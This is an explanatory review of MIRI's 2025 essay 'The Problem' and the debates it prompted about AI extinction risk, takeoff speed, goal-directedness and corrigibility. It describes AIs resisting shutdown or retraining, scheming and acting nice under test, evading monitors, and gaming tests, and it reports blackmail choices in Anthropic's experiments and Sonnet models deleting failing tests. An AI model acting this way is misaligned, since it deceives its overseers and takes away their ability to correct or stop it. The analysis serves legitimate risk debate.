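# “The Problem”: MIRI's 2025 essay on why superhuman AI would cause human extinction

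## Where the essay came from and how it relates to the book

*The Problem* is an introductory essay by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI's staff argue that AI more capable than people would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with methods like today's, and that governments should halt its development worldwide. The essay is free, is about 7,000 words long and requires no technical background. It appeared in 2025, the same year that two of MIRI's senior figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published a book with the same message, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

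Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that "substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific, and military ones". A program that beats everyone at chess, or even one that writes most of the world's software, doesn't meet this definition. An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals other than those its developers intended. It may work extremely well towards a goal nobody chose, without being hostile or broken.

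MIRI sets out the case as five claims:

1. AI progress will not stop at human ability, and systems with the generality of a human mind would probably soon lead to ASI.
2. ASI would very probably show goal-oriented behaviour, meaning that it would persistently change the world so as to bring about a specific long-term outcome, with or without feelings or desires.
3. Its goals would very probably be the wrong ones, because developers don't know how to put chosen goals into the systems they now build.
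4. An ASI with the wrong goals would have reason to take the resources people live on, and would be able to win any fight over them.
5. Governments can still avert this by halting progress towards ASI everywhere, and should start by building an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut frontier projects down.

MIRI's research leadership puts the likelihood of extinction at "upward of 90%", but only "in the absence of an aggressive near-term policy response". People who omit that condition misrepresent a warning about inaction as an unconditional prediction. A reader who accepts the figure but thinks governments have a 40% chance of responding that aggressively would get at least a 54% chance of extinction from the cases where they don't (0.6 × 0.9). The total would also include any danger that remains after a strong response, for which MIRI gives no number.

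Elsewhere in the essay, MIRI claims that extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build ASI with anything like current understanding. The 90% figure also takes in the chance that somebody builds ASI at all. It summarizes what a few people believe, comes with no date, and isn't derived by multiplying probabilities for the separate steps. Most of the experts whom MIRI quotes in support are less sure. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI, has given 10% over twenty years and, on another occasion, more than 50%. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on aligning superintelligence, gave a range of 10% to 90%.

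### Why a research institute took up persuasion

MIRI began writing for newcomers late in its history. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, initially to speed up the development of smarter-than-human AI, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to what is now called alignment, the problem of getting such an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Alignment remained its main concern for most of the next two decades, though it also spent years building communities of people interested in the problem. In late 2020, Soares judged that the research push MIRI had begun in 2017 had largely failed.

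MIRI scaled back its alignment research from late 2020 and began moving to public awareness and governance in 2023, according to its end-of-year update (MIRI, 2024). Its 2024 Mission and Strategy Update made the new priorities official, on the grounds that alignment research, at MIRI and elsewhere, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". Harlan Stewart, writing in MIRI's newsletter, attributed the change both to falling confidence that anyone would solve alignment in time and to rising hope, "relatively speaking", for agreements between governments to slow frontier AI. Part of that hope came from the response to a blunt 2023 op-ed by Yudkowsky, which was the most viewed page on *TIME* magazine's website for a week. MIRI's leaders thought the new plan was very unlikely to save anyone, but they considered every alternative they knew of even less likely to.

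In the essay, MIRI supports its pessimism by citing its two decades of studying the problem, experience that few other groups have. But MIRI is one small organisation, and its failure with the approaches it chose is weaker evidence about what a much larger field might achieve.

The essay grew out of the communications strategy that MIRI (2024) published in May of that year. Gretta Duleba, then its communications manager, said the objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. She named policymakers and their staff as the main audience, followed by their advisers and the general public, and said most of the material would be "fairly basic, 101-level". Her list of projects began with a new website making the basic case to newcomers, a short book for general readers, and a detailed online reference for the complications the book would have to leave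 out. All three now exist, and *The Problem* is the centrepiece of the website.

Mitchell Howe wrote in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* that the text was the hardest part of the new site, because MIRI was explaining upsetting and sometimes technical ideas to people less familiar with the subject than its usual audience. The team made "many false starts" and missed its 2024 launch dates. Staff also disagreed about what readers would find convincing. The senior people knew how clever insiders go wrong, while the new writers had taught difficult ideas to more ordinary audiences, and each group doubted the other's approach. Duleba tried to settle some of this by having long conversations with people who had varying exposure to the topic.

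### Dates, authors and versions

The website version went up in February 2025, together with MIRI's much shorter summary, *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats*. The Briefing has two parts, one on why extinction is the default result of ASI and one on why survival probably depends on delaying it. It covers each step in a few sentences, with links marked "More", and leaves out the 90% figure. The two documents agree on timing. In the Briefing, MIRI says it would not be surprised if ASI arrived within two or five years, and would be surprised if it were still more than twenty years away.

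At first MIRI did little to publicize either. It first presented *The Problem* as its "new go-to explainer" in its newsletter of 3 July 2025, adding that this held at least until the book came out. *The Problem* (2025) appeared on 5 August on LessWrong, an online forum whose regulars have argued about AI risk for years. Readers there soon complained that one sentence exaggerated how quickly AI overtakes people.

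According to a footnote to the LessWrong text of *The Problem*, Rob Bensinger, a long-serving member of MIRI's communications staff, was the main author, and Howe made major contributions throughout. Soares and Yudkowsky reviewed the text, and Duleba oversaw the project. MIRI calls it a team effort. The essay's "we" refers to the institute, and the probability it gives is the research leadership's estimate rather than Bensinger's.

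The website and LessWrong texts differ only in small points of wording. Both say that game-playing and protein-folding AIs spent little or no time at the level of top professionals, but the website has "before surpassing human abilities" and LessWrong has "before vastly surpassing human abilities". Likewise, AlphaGo Zero, the program that taught itself the board game Go in three days, became "more capable than any human player" on the website and "vastly more capable" on LessWrong. No step of the argument depends on "vastly", but the word makes the factual claim stronger, so anyone quoting the passage should say which version they are using.

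### The two lists behind it

Before 2025 MIRI had no short introduction of this kind. At the end of 2024 it was still sending newcomers to a TED talk by Yudkowsky or, if they wanted something longer, to his *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). *AGI Ruin* consists of 43 numbered points about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the breadth of human ability. Yudkowsky called it a poorly organised list of rants. He assumed that readers already accepted orthogonality (a mind of any level of intelligence can have almost any goal) and instrumental convergence (most goals give an agent reason to gather resources and remove threats). He wrote that anyone who didn't know these ideas needed a different introduction.

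*The Problem* is that different introduction. Bensinger and Howe keep both ideas but drop the names, and they explain the second with Stockfish, a chess program that takes pieces because doing so helps it win. They also keep Yudkowsky's central difficulty, the first critical try. Engineers normally learn from failure, but the first time an AI could take over if it chose to, a safety failure might leave nobody to learn from it. They repeat another of the 43 points almost word for word, that many alignment problems will not appear in systems too weak to be dangerous.

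The essay leaves out much else. In 2022 Yudkowsky described how an AI might order DNA by email, have an unwitting person mix the resulting proteins, and use them as a first step toward lethal nanomachines. The essay mentions small machines and engineered microbes only in general terms. It also omits Yudkowsky's clarification that he would have been satisfied with a powerful AI that carried out one great engineering task with less than an even chance of killing more than a billion people. Without that clarification, newcomers may think that MIRI demands perfect alignment and despairs because perfection is out of reach.

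The biggest change is in the proposed solution. Yudkowsky's fourth point in 2022 was that people can't just decide not to build AGI, because the chips are everywhere and the algorithms keep improving. Restraint by the leading developers would only delay it unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide. He looked instead to a "pivotal act", a single large action by an aligned AI that would prevent everyone else from building a dangerous one. (His usual example, which he did not actually recommend, was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI.) "The Problem" drops the pivotal act and calls for what the fourth point had treated as an exception, a worldwide ban with tight control over what it takes to build ASI. This reflects MIRI's 2024 change of strategy. Its pessimism about the technical problem had hardly changed, but it now thought governments might do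 more.

Bensinger had already written a simpler version in April 2023, with ten basic reasons to expect disaster. He had been citing *AGI Ruin* but found it long and too focused on particular technical problems. Parts of *The Problem* clearly developed from his list. His first reason, that AI able to do science would quickly outrun human scientists, became the first claim, including the example of Go programs going from hopeless to unbeatable within a year. His complaints about opaque systems and a field that doesn't take the danger seriously went into the third. *The Problem* also reuses his lottery comparison. A person can't claim a 50% chance of winning just because there are two outcomes, and MIRI thinks hopes of a good result from ASI often rest on the same mistake.

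Most of what Bensinger left out was the more abstract material. In 2023 he argued that the danger lay in plans themselves. If someone carried out a randomly chosen plan for some superhumanly ambitious feat of technology, it would very probably kill everyone, because effective plans tend to include seizing resources and eliminating threats. He thought it was a misconception to blame something murky about "agents". The 2025 essay centres on goal-oriented behaviour, which it defines without requiring an inner life. This is easier to follow and gives critics a clearer target, since they can ask whether real AI systems behave that way. The essay also drops an argument from the history of computer security, where robust software lags far behind ordinary software. The ten reasons contained no policy proposal.

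On the website, MIRI uses "Learn more" links to cover three further questions: why to expect smarter-than-human AI soon, why alignment looks so hard in technical detail, and what a takeover might look like. The LessWrong text doesn't have these links, so its readers get the conclusions on these points with less of the support. The third and fourth claims depend heavily on two of the points, the technical difficulty and the takeover.

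### The book

In a note at the top of the LessWrong version, MIRI says it wrote the essay independently of the book and not as a preview of it. MIRI expected the essay to stay useful after the book came out because "the book is long and costs money". In a comment on the book's announcement, a MIRI employee said that the two had different main writers, and expected the book to be strictly better for anyone willing to read something longer.

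*The Problem* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* were drafted separately, but the thinking behind them was shared. The book and the website came out of the same 2024 plan, and the book's authors reviewed the essay. The essay's fifth section begins "If anyone builds ASI, everyone dies", and the Briefing uses the book's exact title. The UK publisher's page for the book describes superintelligence as a "global suicide bomb", a phrase that also appears in the essay. The agreement between the essay and the book is therefore not a sign that two sets of authors reached the conclusion independently.

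*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) covers much of the same ground as the essay. Soares announced the book in May 2025, in *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, as a concise work of about 60,000 words for a broad audience, which makes it eight or nine times as long as the essay. The US edition went on sale on 16 September at $30 for 272 pages. The first chapter discusses whether there is a practical ceiling on intelligence. The second is called "Grown, Not Crafted", close to the essay's phrase "grown, not designed", and the sixth, "We'd Lose", matches the essay's argument that ASI could destroy humanity. The book uses its extra length for parables and for one extinction scenario told as a story, whereas the essay only describes the kinds of action an ASI might take and the reasons for them.

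The online supplement, the third item in Duleba's plan, has a draft treaty and a page for each chapter of the book, with answers to common questions and longer discussions. In *Resources for Introduction*, Yudkowsky and Soares warn that it is "not designed to be read end-to-end" and say that the book contains the entire core argument. MIRI credits "Mitch, Rob, and the rest of the MIRI communications team" with assembling it. The two named are presumably Howe and Bensinger, the essay's principal writers. For a reader with a particular objection, the supplement is often more useful than the essay, which addresses most objections in a paragraph or less.

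MIRI reported that the book placed eighth and seventh on the *New York Times* bestseller list and that *The New Yorker* and *The Guardian* named it among the best books of 2025. US Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy at a congressional hearing in January 2026. MIRI's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* (2025) includes an endorsement from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, that is more guarded than the book's title. Bengio called the book's scenario "thought-provoking" and useful for bringing out risks, but did not say that everyone would die.

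Reviewers who knew the debate were more critical. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found the book more accessible than its authors' earlier writing but "significantly less coherent", with examples that don't quite make sense and premises left partly unexplained. Jakub Kraus (2025) stated his objection in his title, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Collier's complaint is partly about how Yudkowsky and Soares wrote, so it doesn't necessarily apply to the essay, which other people drafted. Objections to the book's premises are more likely to apply, since the essay shares most of them.

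## How far and how fast AI would pass human ability

The essay's first claim is that there "isn't a ceiling at human-level capabilities". MIRI means that AI can become far more capable than people and probably won't stay at their level for long. Few of the essay's critics dispute that AI can far surpass people, but many dispute how quickly it would do so, and much of MIRI's pessimism depends on that speed.

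### Room above human level

MIRI first argues that once people have found a way to automate a task, computers have generally ended up doing it far better and faster than people, and on a far larger scale. Its main examples are protein folding and the board game Go, where programs passed the whole range of professional players within a year.

Hardware is another reason to expect AI to go further. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and a computer's memory can be vastly larger than a brain's, though brains still use far less energy. Current systems already write prose and code orders of magnitude faster than anyone can type, and MIRI sees no reason for AI to lose that advantage once it has the rest of a scientist's skills. The gap in switching speed suggests that physics allows much faster thinking than brains can do, though it doesn't measure speed of thought,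 since a computer may need an enormous number of switches to do what a brain does in a few steps.

Software is also easy to change. Engineers can redesign an AI even after its release, and an AI that was good at AI research could redesign itself. Each improvement might make it better at finding the next one, a feedback loop that the mathematician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion". This is the only one of MIRI's general arguments that explains how AI could quickly pass human level. The others show that abilities far above human level are possible.

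The last argument is about evolution. Humans are a young species whose brains didn't evolve for science, and they are bad at some things science needs, such as mental arithmetic. Biology also limited the evolution of larger brains. MIRI's example is the birth canal, which can't widen much without making it harder to walk upright. Engineers, by contrast, can sometimes give an AI more computing power just by connecting more chips. A commenter on MIRI's LessWrong text pointed out that the birth canal doesn't limit adult brains, which grow a great deal after birth, and that energy use and the weight of the head are more important limits. The example is therefore poor, but the argument still holds, because a data centre can exceed those limits too.

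*Comments on MIRI's The Problem* (2025), a mostly favourable review, calls the lack of a ceiling an important truth that many people reject because they want it to be false. It still disagrees with MIRI about a "slippery slope" from human-level AI to ASI. These positions are consistent, because MIRI concludes from its arguments only that AI is much less likely to stay "for a long period of time" at the level of the best human scientists. MIRI's critics care about a period of about three years, which might not count as long.

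### Scientists at ten thousand times the speed

MIRI later argues that ASI could defeat humanity because AI could far exceed human ability. It asks readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times normal human speed. In one week, each would do 10,000 weeks of thinking, or about 190 years (MIRI rounds this to 200). It calls this a minimum because computers could be faster still, and digital minds might think in better ways and share information more easily. MIRI argues that ASI would win a war against humanity for the same reason that a 21st-century army would beat an 11th-century one.

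MIRI describes this as two hundred years of "scientific progress" a week, but the calculation only gives two hundred years of thinking. MIRI admits the difference a few lines later, noting that a car that goes 100 times faster wouldn't let its owner buy groceries 100 times faster, because traffic and walking around the store would still take time.

Waiting for experiments can greatly limit how much faster thinking speeds up research. Suppose scientists spend 90% of a project thinking and 10% waiting for experiments. If they think 10,000 times faster but the experiments take as long as before, they finish the project only about ten times faster. To finish it 1,000 times faster, they would also have to cut the waiting by about 99%.

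MIRI thinks an ASI could greatly reduce the time it spends on physical tests. Software developers at Google test several designs a day because tests cost them little, while space probe designers rely on careful planning and simulations because their tests are expensive. An ASI would work like the probe designers, because it would think so fast that every test would be slow by comparison. It would also favour very small machines or engineered microbes, which can run experiments and build things much faster than human-sized equipment. All of this seems plausible, but MIRI doesn't estimate how far planning can replace testing, and the time saved depends almost entirely on that.

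One commenter on MIRI's LessWrong text said the two hundred years "sounds like nonsense" because science moves unevenly. One discovery may open the way to many others, and then a field may stall because the problems are hard, the instruments don't exist or everyone has taken a wrong turn. The commenter added that geniuses get stuck too, that some questions need equipment like the Large Hadron Collider, and that simulations eventually diverge from reality.

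That is a good objection to the claim of two hundred years of progress a week, but a weaker one to the claim that ASI would win, because a much smaller advantage might be enough. A civilization that developed technology only ten times faster than ours would be a century ahead in about eleven years. Still, eleven years would give people far more time to notice and respond than a few weeks.

Another reader suggested quoting Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who describes future AI as a "country of geniuses". A contributor to the essay replied that MIRI had used similar images for years but wanted to make a different point. In the contributor's view, Amodei conveniently assumes that progress stops once the geniuses arrive, whereas MIRI expects them to keep improving.

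### How quickly AI has overtaken people

The essay makes its boldest claim about speed in a list of common mistakes. MIRI writes that "as soon as AI can do X at all (or very soon afterwards)", it "vastly outstrips" every human at X. MIRI says this has happened so often that it barely needs mentioning, and that it would be "incredibly strange" if the pattern broke for skills AI didn't yet have, such as original science and engineering.

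In the comments on MIRI's LessWrong text, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research asked for a citation for the statement. He thought that, as of August 2025, it was false for Go, chess, mathematics, essays, code and recognizing a dog in a picture. It is mostly true of Go if "doing Go at all" means beating one of the top thousand professionals, but he considered that definition cherry-picked.

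A reply from the MIRI side agreed that the passage was "decidedly hyperbolic" and gave rough dates:

| Task | AI could do it at all | AI was far better than people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | mid-1960s | mid-2000s | about 40 years |
| Go | 2009 | 2017 | about 8 years |
| Recognizing a dog in an image | 2012 | about 2017 | about 5 years |

Another commenter gave a fuller history of Go programs. By 2011 the program Zen had reached the rank of amateur 5 dan, better than the vast majority of hobbyists, and by 2014 programs were probably useful practice partners even for people trying to turn professional. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016, winning the second match four games to one. So MIRI is roughly right that Go programs passed the whole range of professionals within a year, but it leaves out the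 years they spent at strong amateur level, which makes the progress look more sudden than it was. The three days that AlphaGo Zero took to teach itself Go are also a poor guide to takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, because they cover only one program's training and not the years researchers had spent learning how to build it.

The reply from the MIRI side also defended the sentence by counting advantages such as speed and cost. Suppose a job requires spotting dogs with an error rate below 10%. The best program of 2012 wasn't good enough, but by 2014 or 2015 some programs were, and they were immediately faster and cheaper than a person and never got tired. On this reading, AI overtakes people almost as soon as it can do the job. Greenblatt called the reading "gerrymandered". He agreed that AI is much cheaper and faster once it can fully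 automate a task, but he took MIRI to be talking about the quality of the work, where the gap has usually lasted years.

Another commenter cited the research group AI Impacts, which has studied how long AI takes to cross the range of human performance. According to the commenter, AI typically does so within ten years and often within a few, which is fast compared with most earlier technologies.

In reply, MIRI's side proposed a milder version: once AI can compete with professionals at a task, people usually can't keep up for more than a handful of years. Greenblatt thought this was reasonable. An employee who had worked on the essay wrote that Greenblatt's comment was the only substantive one so far that justified pressing for a change. But MIRI kept the original sentence, which was still in the LessWrong text in March 2026 and on the institute's website that September, thirteen months after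 the exchange.

### What a few years would change

Buck Shlegeris, Greenblatt's colleague at Redwood, argued that the milder version "substantially complicates the argument for AI takeover". If AIs about as good as people at software engineering, AI research and computer security exist for several years before anything vastly better, everyone will have seen that AI is a huge deal by the time ASI arrives. Researchers can study when human-level systems turn against their overseers, and test remedies. They can also use these systems for safety research, or give them jobs that nobody should trust a superintelligence with. Shlegeris expected some danger from the human-level systems, but thought people could probably control them.

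Shlegeris wrote that a window of three years made an AI takeover look about three times less likely, and he put the overall probability of takeover at roughly 35%. MIRI's figure of more than 90% is for extinction without a strong policy response, so the two numbers don't measure quite the same thing, but the difference is large. Shlegeris traced much of his disagreement with MIRI to takeoff speed.

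Shlegeris compared the essay to a warning that an enemy will invade America's East Coast, written by people who don't know which coast the enemy will choose. A bigger army may be the right answer either way, but readers can't judge the argument well if it describes only one possibility. The employee who had worked on MIRI's essay replied that it wasn't clear the West Coast would be any better, and that the intended readers didn't know geography. The employee was about 70% confident that most of the essay's points also hold in a slow takeoff. This dispute isn't hard to explain, even in an introduction that can't cover every disagreement among specialists. As Shlegeris said, ordinary readers can tell the difference between human-level AI being around for a few years and superintelligence appearing suddenly.

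Nobody in the discussion knew how long the window would be. One commenter's median estimate was about 18 months, which they called "a vibe rather than a precise position". Greenblatt thought it was plausible that there would be six months to a year or more with AIs that were very helpful for safety work.

Greenblatt also estimated how much work AIs could do if they were somewhat better than the top human experts at AI research, safety research and philosophy, and aligned well enough to try hard even when people couldn't easily check the results. He assumed their developer would spend 20% of its resources on safety and the rest on making AI more capable. He guessed, with very wide error bars, that the AIs would supply 3 million years of labour per year, with each copy working at 50 times human speed.

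That is equivalent to 60,000 copies running at once (3 million divided by 50), of which 12,000 work on safety. In two months, each does 100 months of work, or a little over eight years. Greenblatt rounds the total to 10,000 top experts working for eight years. In six months, each does 25 years of work, and he expected the real figure to be higher because the AIs would keep improving.

At 50 times human speed, an AI would do about a year of thinking in a week, compared with nearly two centuries in the essay's example. Both speeds could be right, because Greenblatt was describing the first systems to pass the experts, while MIRI was describing ASI. But the objection about experiments applies to both. Greenblatt's AIs would have little computing power for each year of labour, which matters less for theory than for testing ideas on large models. He acknowledged that his optimism would not hold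 if alignment research depends heavily on computing power, or if takeoff is very fast.

The employee defending MIRI's essay thought Greenblatt had assumed what he needed to prove by starting with AIs that were already aligned. The employee also saw no reason why AI should speed up safety research as much as everything else, and expected safety to be at a permanent disadvantage. Greenblatt himself assigns 48,000 AI copies to making AI more capable, four times as many as he assigns to safety.

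Greenblatt agreed that developers might never reach his starting point. He estimated that, if nobody made a special effort to prevent it, there was around a 40% chance that such systems would scheme, meaning that they would hide their aims from their overseers until they could act on them. He gave only about a 35% chance that three things would all happen: scheming wouldn't appear until after AI had passed the experts, there would be a decent amount of time, and people would successfully hand safety research over to AI.

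Yudkowsky answered that a slower takeoff doesn't remove the first critical try. The LessWrong moderator who recommended MIRI's essay to the site's readers agreed that it overstated the speed, but wouldn't have felt much more hopeful with two to five years of slightly superhuman AI to study. So a slow takeoff helps only if people can trust or control the AIs they have in the meantime, and if companies use the time. A reader who doubts that takeoff will be fast can accept MIRI's 90% only if they believe that alignment is too hard for years of expert work to solve, or that nobody will do the work.

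## Why it would have goals, and why they would be the wrong ones

Whether people could trust a human-level AI depends on what it is trying to do. MIRI claims that an ASI would very probably pursue its own goals, and that those goals would very probably be the wrong ones.

### Why long tasks call for goals

MIRI argues that solving problems over a long period is "essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior". Any long project runs into surprises, so to finish one reliably, an AI needs the skill to change its plans and a disposition to keep going. MIRI uses the word "goal" to mean only this combination of skill and disposition.

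The chess program Stockfish pursues a goal on a small scale. It plays to win whatever its opponent does, and changes its plans at once when something blocks them. MIRI thinks ChatGPT seemed to lack goals for the same reason it was bad at long tasks, such as writing a long series of novels with plenty of foreshadowing. Companies want AI that can finish long tasks, so MIRI expected their systems to look more goal-oriented as they improved.

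The danger is that people, shutdown and retraining can all be obstacles to an AI's goal. Suppose the goal is to move a ball up a hill. A person can be in the way, just as a wall can. If someone switches the AI off, the ball may never reach the top, so the AI has a reason to prevent the shutdown even if it doesn't fear death. If the developers try to retrain it to move the ball down the hill instead, the AI will count that as a failure, because its goal is still to get the ball to the top. MIRI concludes that developers might be unable to correct an AI's goals once it is powerful enough to resist.

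Stockfish doesn't resist when someone closes the program, because it can only make chess moves. MIRI describes an AI that can act in the wider world and understands that people could stop it.

### Diagnostic dilution

*MIRI's “The Problem” hinges on diagnostic dilution*, an August 2025 LessWrong post, argues that this argument skips a step. It illustrates the mistake with a faulty estimate of how many children a stranger has. The answer is certainly a non-negative 32-bit integer, a whole number that can run into the billions. More than 99.9% of those integers are above one million, so by this faulty reasoning the stranger probably has over a million children.

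The mistake is to replace a specific fact with a vaguer one that it implies. Let X be "this is a number of children", Y be "this is a 32-bit integer" and A be "it is above one million". X implies Y, and the probability of A given Y is close to 1 if every 32-bit integer is equally likely. But we know X, and the probability of A given X is practically zero.

The critic says MIRI makes the same mistake about AI. An AI that builds football stadiums would have to cope with unreliable suppliers, negotiate with planners and decide where to spend money, so it would look goal-oriented. MIRI says that goal-oriented systems in general tend to remove anyone who threatens their goals, but building a stadium doesn't require that. A developer might assemble the AI from specialist AIs that had each worked well on smaller projects, or train it in a detailed simulation of a city. The critic argues that either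 way, the AI would learn the persistence it needed for the job and might not learn any more.

One commenter replied that a stadium is too easy an example. People already know how to build one and can check the result, but nobody could break eliminating all disease into familiar pieces or simulate it accurately. The critic thought curing disease was still mostly science, negotiation and project management. Another commenter noted that a stadium has a completion date, and that an AI trying to maximize a stadium's income indefinitely would have much more use for power.

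In a further reply, a commenter supposed that 99% of goal-oriented systems are dangerous but half of the systems that do long tasks are safe. Systems that do long tasks could then make up at most 2% of goal-oriented systems (0.01 ÷ 0.5). The commenter argued that this would be strange, since such systems are the standard example of a goal-oriented system. The critic answered that a figure like 99% comes from imagining agents in general, and that the practical ways of doing a useful task could easily be a tiny part of what is being imagined.

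The critic has found a gap in MIRI's argument. A stadium builder must get around late deliveries, but that doesn't mean it must get around its own supervisors. MIRI's argument requires persistence to be a general habit that extends to supervisors unless training makes an exception for them. The critic found a little evidence for this in Anthropic's tests. When researchers told recent models to put their goal above all else, and blackmail or murder was the only way to avoid shutdown, the models chose one of those fairly often. On the other hand, although coding models work hard to pass automatic checks, and sometimes cheat, the critic had never seen one talk a user into asking for something easier.

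### Growing an AI with the right goal

If persistence does generalize, the outcome depends on which goal the AI pursues. Developers of modern AI write a learning algorithm, which adjusts a neural network until it performs well on the training data, rather than writing the goal themselves. This is why MIRI describes AIs as "grown", and it quotes Hinton's remark that designing the learning algorithm is a bit like designing the principle of evolution.

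Some researchers are trying to work out what happens inside these networks, but MIRI doubts that better tools would be enough. The same planning that makes an AI useful would make it dangerous, so there is no separate "badness" circuit to remove. If developers reject every AI whose thoughts look dangerous, they may end up selecting AIs whose dangerous thoughts they can't detect.

MIRI divides the problem into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means choosing the right goal to train an AI towards. It fails the way wishes fail in fairy tales, when someone gets exactly what they asked for but not what they wanted. Inner alignment means getting the chosen goal into the AI at all. MIRI considers this the more basic problem, because the choice of goal matters only once developers can put a particular goal into an AI.

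“The Problem” uses human evolution as its main evidence. Natural selection favoured only the spread of an organism's genes, but people came to care about other things instead, such as the taste of sweet and fatty food. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. MIRI expects training to give an AI similar stand-ins for the intended goal, and expects them to stop matching that goal once the AI is clever enough to have new options.

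Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), co-founders of the AI company Mechanize, reject the comparison between evolution and training. Their essay, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, is a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which uses the same analogy. Evolution can change only the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life. Training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly, so they think it is more like a person's upbringing. For example, a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very likely condemn it too.

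Critics are right that training gives developers much finer control than evolution had. MIRI concedes that training is less random, and relies on the narrower point that both processes find simple solutions first and then build on them. But the example of a child absorbing local morals doesn't tell us how reliably a network would take on the values in its training, because the child already has a human brain, including whatever evolved traits make people care what their neighbours think.

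Developers also train chatbots to give answers that people rate highly, which already encourages flattery and style over substance. MIRI expects this method to fail completely when an AI proposes plans too complex for the raters to understand. In July 2023, OpenAI wrote that its current alignment techniques "will not scale to superintelligence". It set up a team to find better ones, then disbanded it ten months later after a wave of resignations.

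MIRI doesn't think a well-funded crash programme would solve alignment either. It would need someone who could distinguish the few experts able to recognize a deadly proposal from the many people with strong incentives to oversell their own proposals.

### Training an AI to accept correction

Peter McCluskey is more hopeful. In *Comments on MIRI's The Problem*, he says he is about 70% confident that researchers already have the basic ideas they need. One of them is corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, retrain it or shut it down. If developers could make an AI corrigible, they wouldn't have to get its other goals right the first time.

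In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that corrigibility conflicts with goal-directed reasoning. He compared training an AI to pursue goals and also accept shutdown to teaching it arithmetic and then asking it to believe, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555. McCluskey replies that the conflict arises only when developers give the AI some other goal as well. Following Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, he proposes making corrigibility the only goal. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) describes an AI whose overriding objective is to empower particular people to guide, correct and control it. Such an AI would have no separate goal that a shutdown could frustrate.

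McCluskey also thinks developers don't need to make an AI perfectly corrigible, because a nearly corrigible one would help its overseers find and fix its remaining faults. Each version could then be more corrigible than the last. This assumes that a small fault leaves the AI willing to help, and that further training can remove the fault.

MIRI's staff are doubtful. In *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, a page of the book's online supplement, they report that simple definitions of corrigibility run into problems even in toy models, and they expect worse problems in real systems. Harms told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in October 2025 that essentially nobody had tested the single-goal idea in practice. He also largely agrees with MIRI that disaster is the default outcome. McCluskey himself warned, in *Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal* (2024), that the companies were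 on track to give their AIs goals that conflict with corrigibility. The proposal gives good reason to doubt that alignment must take generations, but little reason to think the AIs companies are actually building will be safe.

### The first critical try

On the first critical try, developers can no longer count on surviving their mistakes. They have to learn what works from AIs that had no real chance of taking over, and then rely on it with an AI that has a real chance.

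A clever AI may also know when it is being tested. MIRI compares safety tests to checking whether someone would abuse real power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. "Lay low and act nice" is an obvious strategy for an AI with the wrong goals, so good behaviour in a test wouldn't show whether an AI is friendly. A commenter on MIRI's LessWrong text suggested the analogy of a satellite that runs one program on the ground and a different one after launch.

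In the same comments, Yudkowsky compared AI developers to people raising a dragon in their city. They can learn a lot from the harmless baby, but they have to apply what they learn correctly on the first try to an adult that can defeat their army. He said it makes no difference whether the dragon grows up in a day or a decade, or whether there are a hundred dragons with different owners.

He then gave a numerical example. Suppose 24 things change between AIs that are safe to study and AIs that can kill everyone. Researchers spot 12 of them early in weaker systems, foresee another 6 and deliberately produce them in the laboratory, and miss the last 6. Two-thirds of the solutions they have tested survive those 6 surprises, but the other third fail, and he concluded that everyone would die as a result.

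Yudkowsky made these numbers up to illustrate the problem, and Shlegeris disputed the view behind them. He saw no reason why two dozen things should change together if progress is gradual. He also said that a gap doesn't mean people will fail to cross it, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

Shlegeris mainly argued that AIs might become willing to turn on people long before or long after they become able to win. If they become willing much earlier, researchers can catch weak AIs plotting, try remedies and see which ones work. If they become willing much later, people will have AIs that are more capable than humans but not yet hostile, and can use them to work on alignment. The worst case is that AIs become willing and able at about the same time, and he saw no strong argument that this would happen. He agreed that it would be foolish to trust an AI with power just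 because it had behaved well when it had none.

Another commenter questioned the conclusion of Yudkowsky's calculation, asking why everyone would die if two-thirds of the safeguards still worked. Suppose several monitors watch an AI for dangerous thoughts and any one of them can trigger a shutdown, so the AI has to get past them all. If there are three monitors and each has an independent one-in-three chance of failing, all three fail only about 4% of the time. If people needed all three to work, they would survive only about 30% of the time. But an AI trying to escape would look for a weakness the monitors shared, and then the 4% estimate would be much too low.

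Yudkowsky replied to Shlegeris that current methods were already failing. Anthropic's Sonnet models deleted tests that their code couldn't pass, he said, and nobody had stopped development to wait for a fix. Shlegeris expected AI companies to be far more reckless than the careful developers in his argument. He was arguing only that experiments on weaker AIs could help.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (May 2026). One of his examples is the Viking 1 lander on Mars, which NASA engineers could repair by radio. In 1982 they sent a software update for its battery, which accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and they never regained contact. They had planned for mistakes, but this one removed their means of correcting any. A flaw in an AI's corrigibility could likewise leave its developers unable to correct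 the AI.

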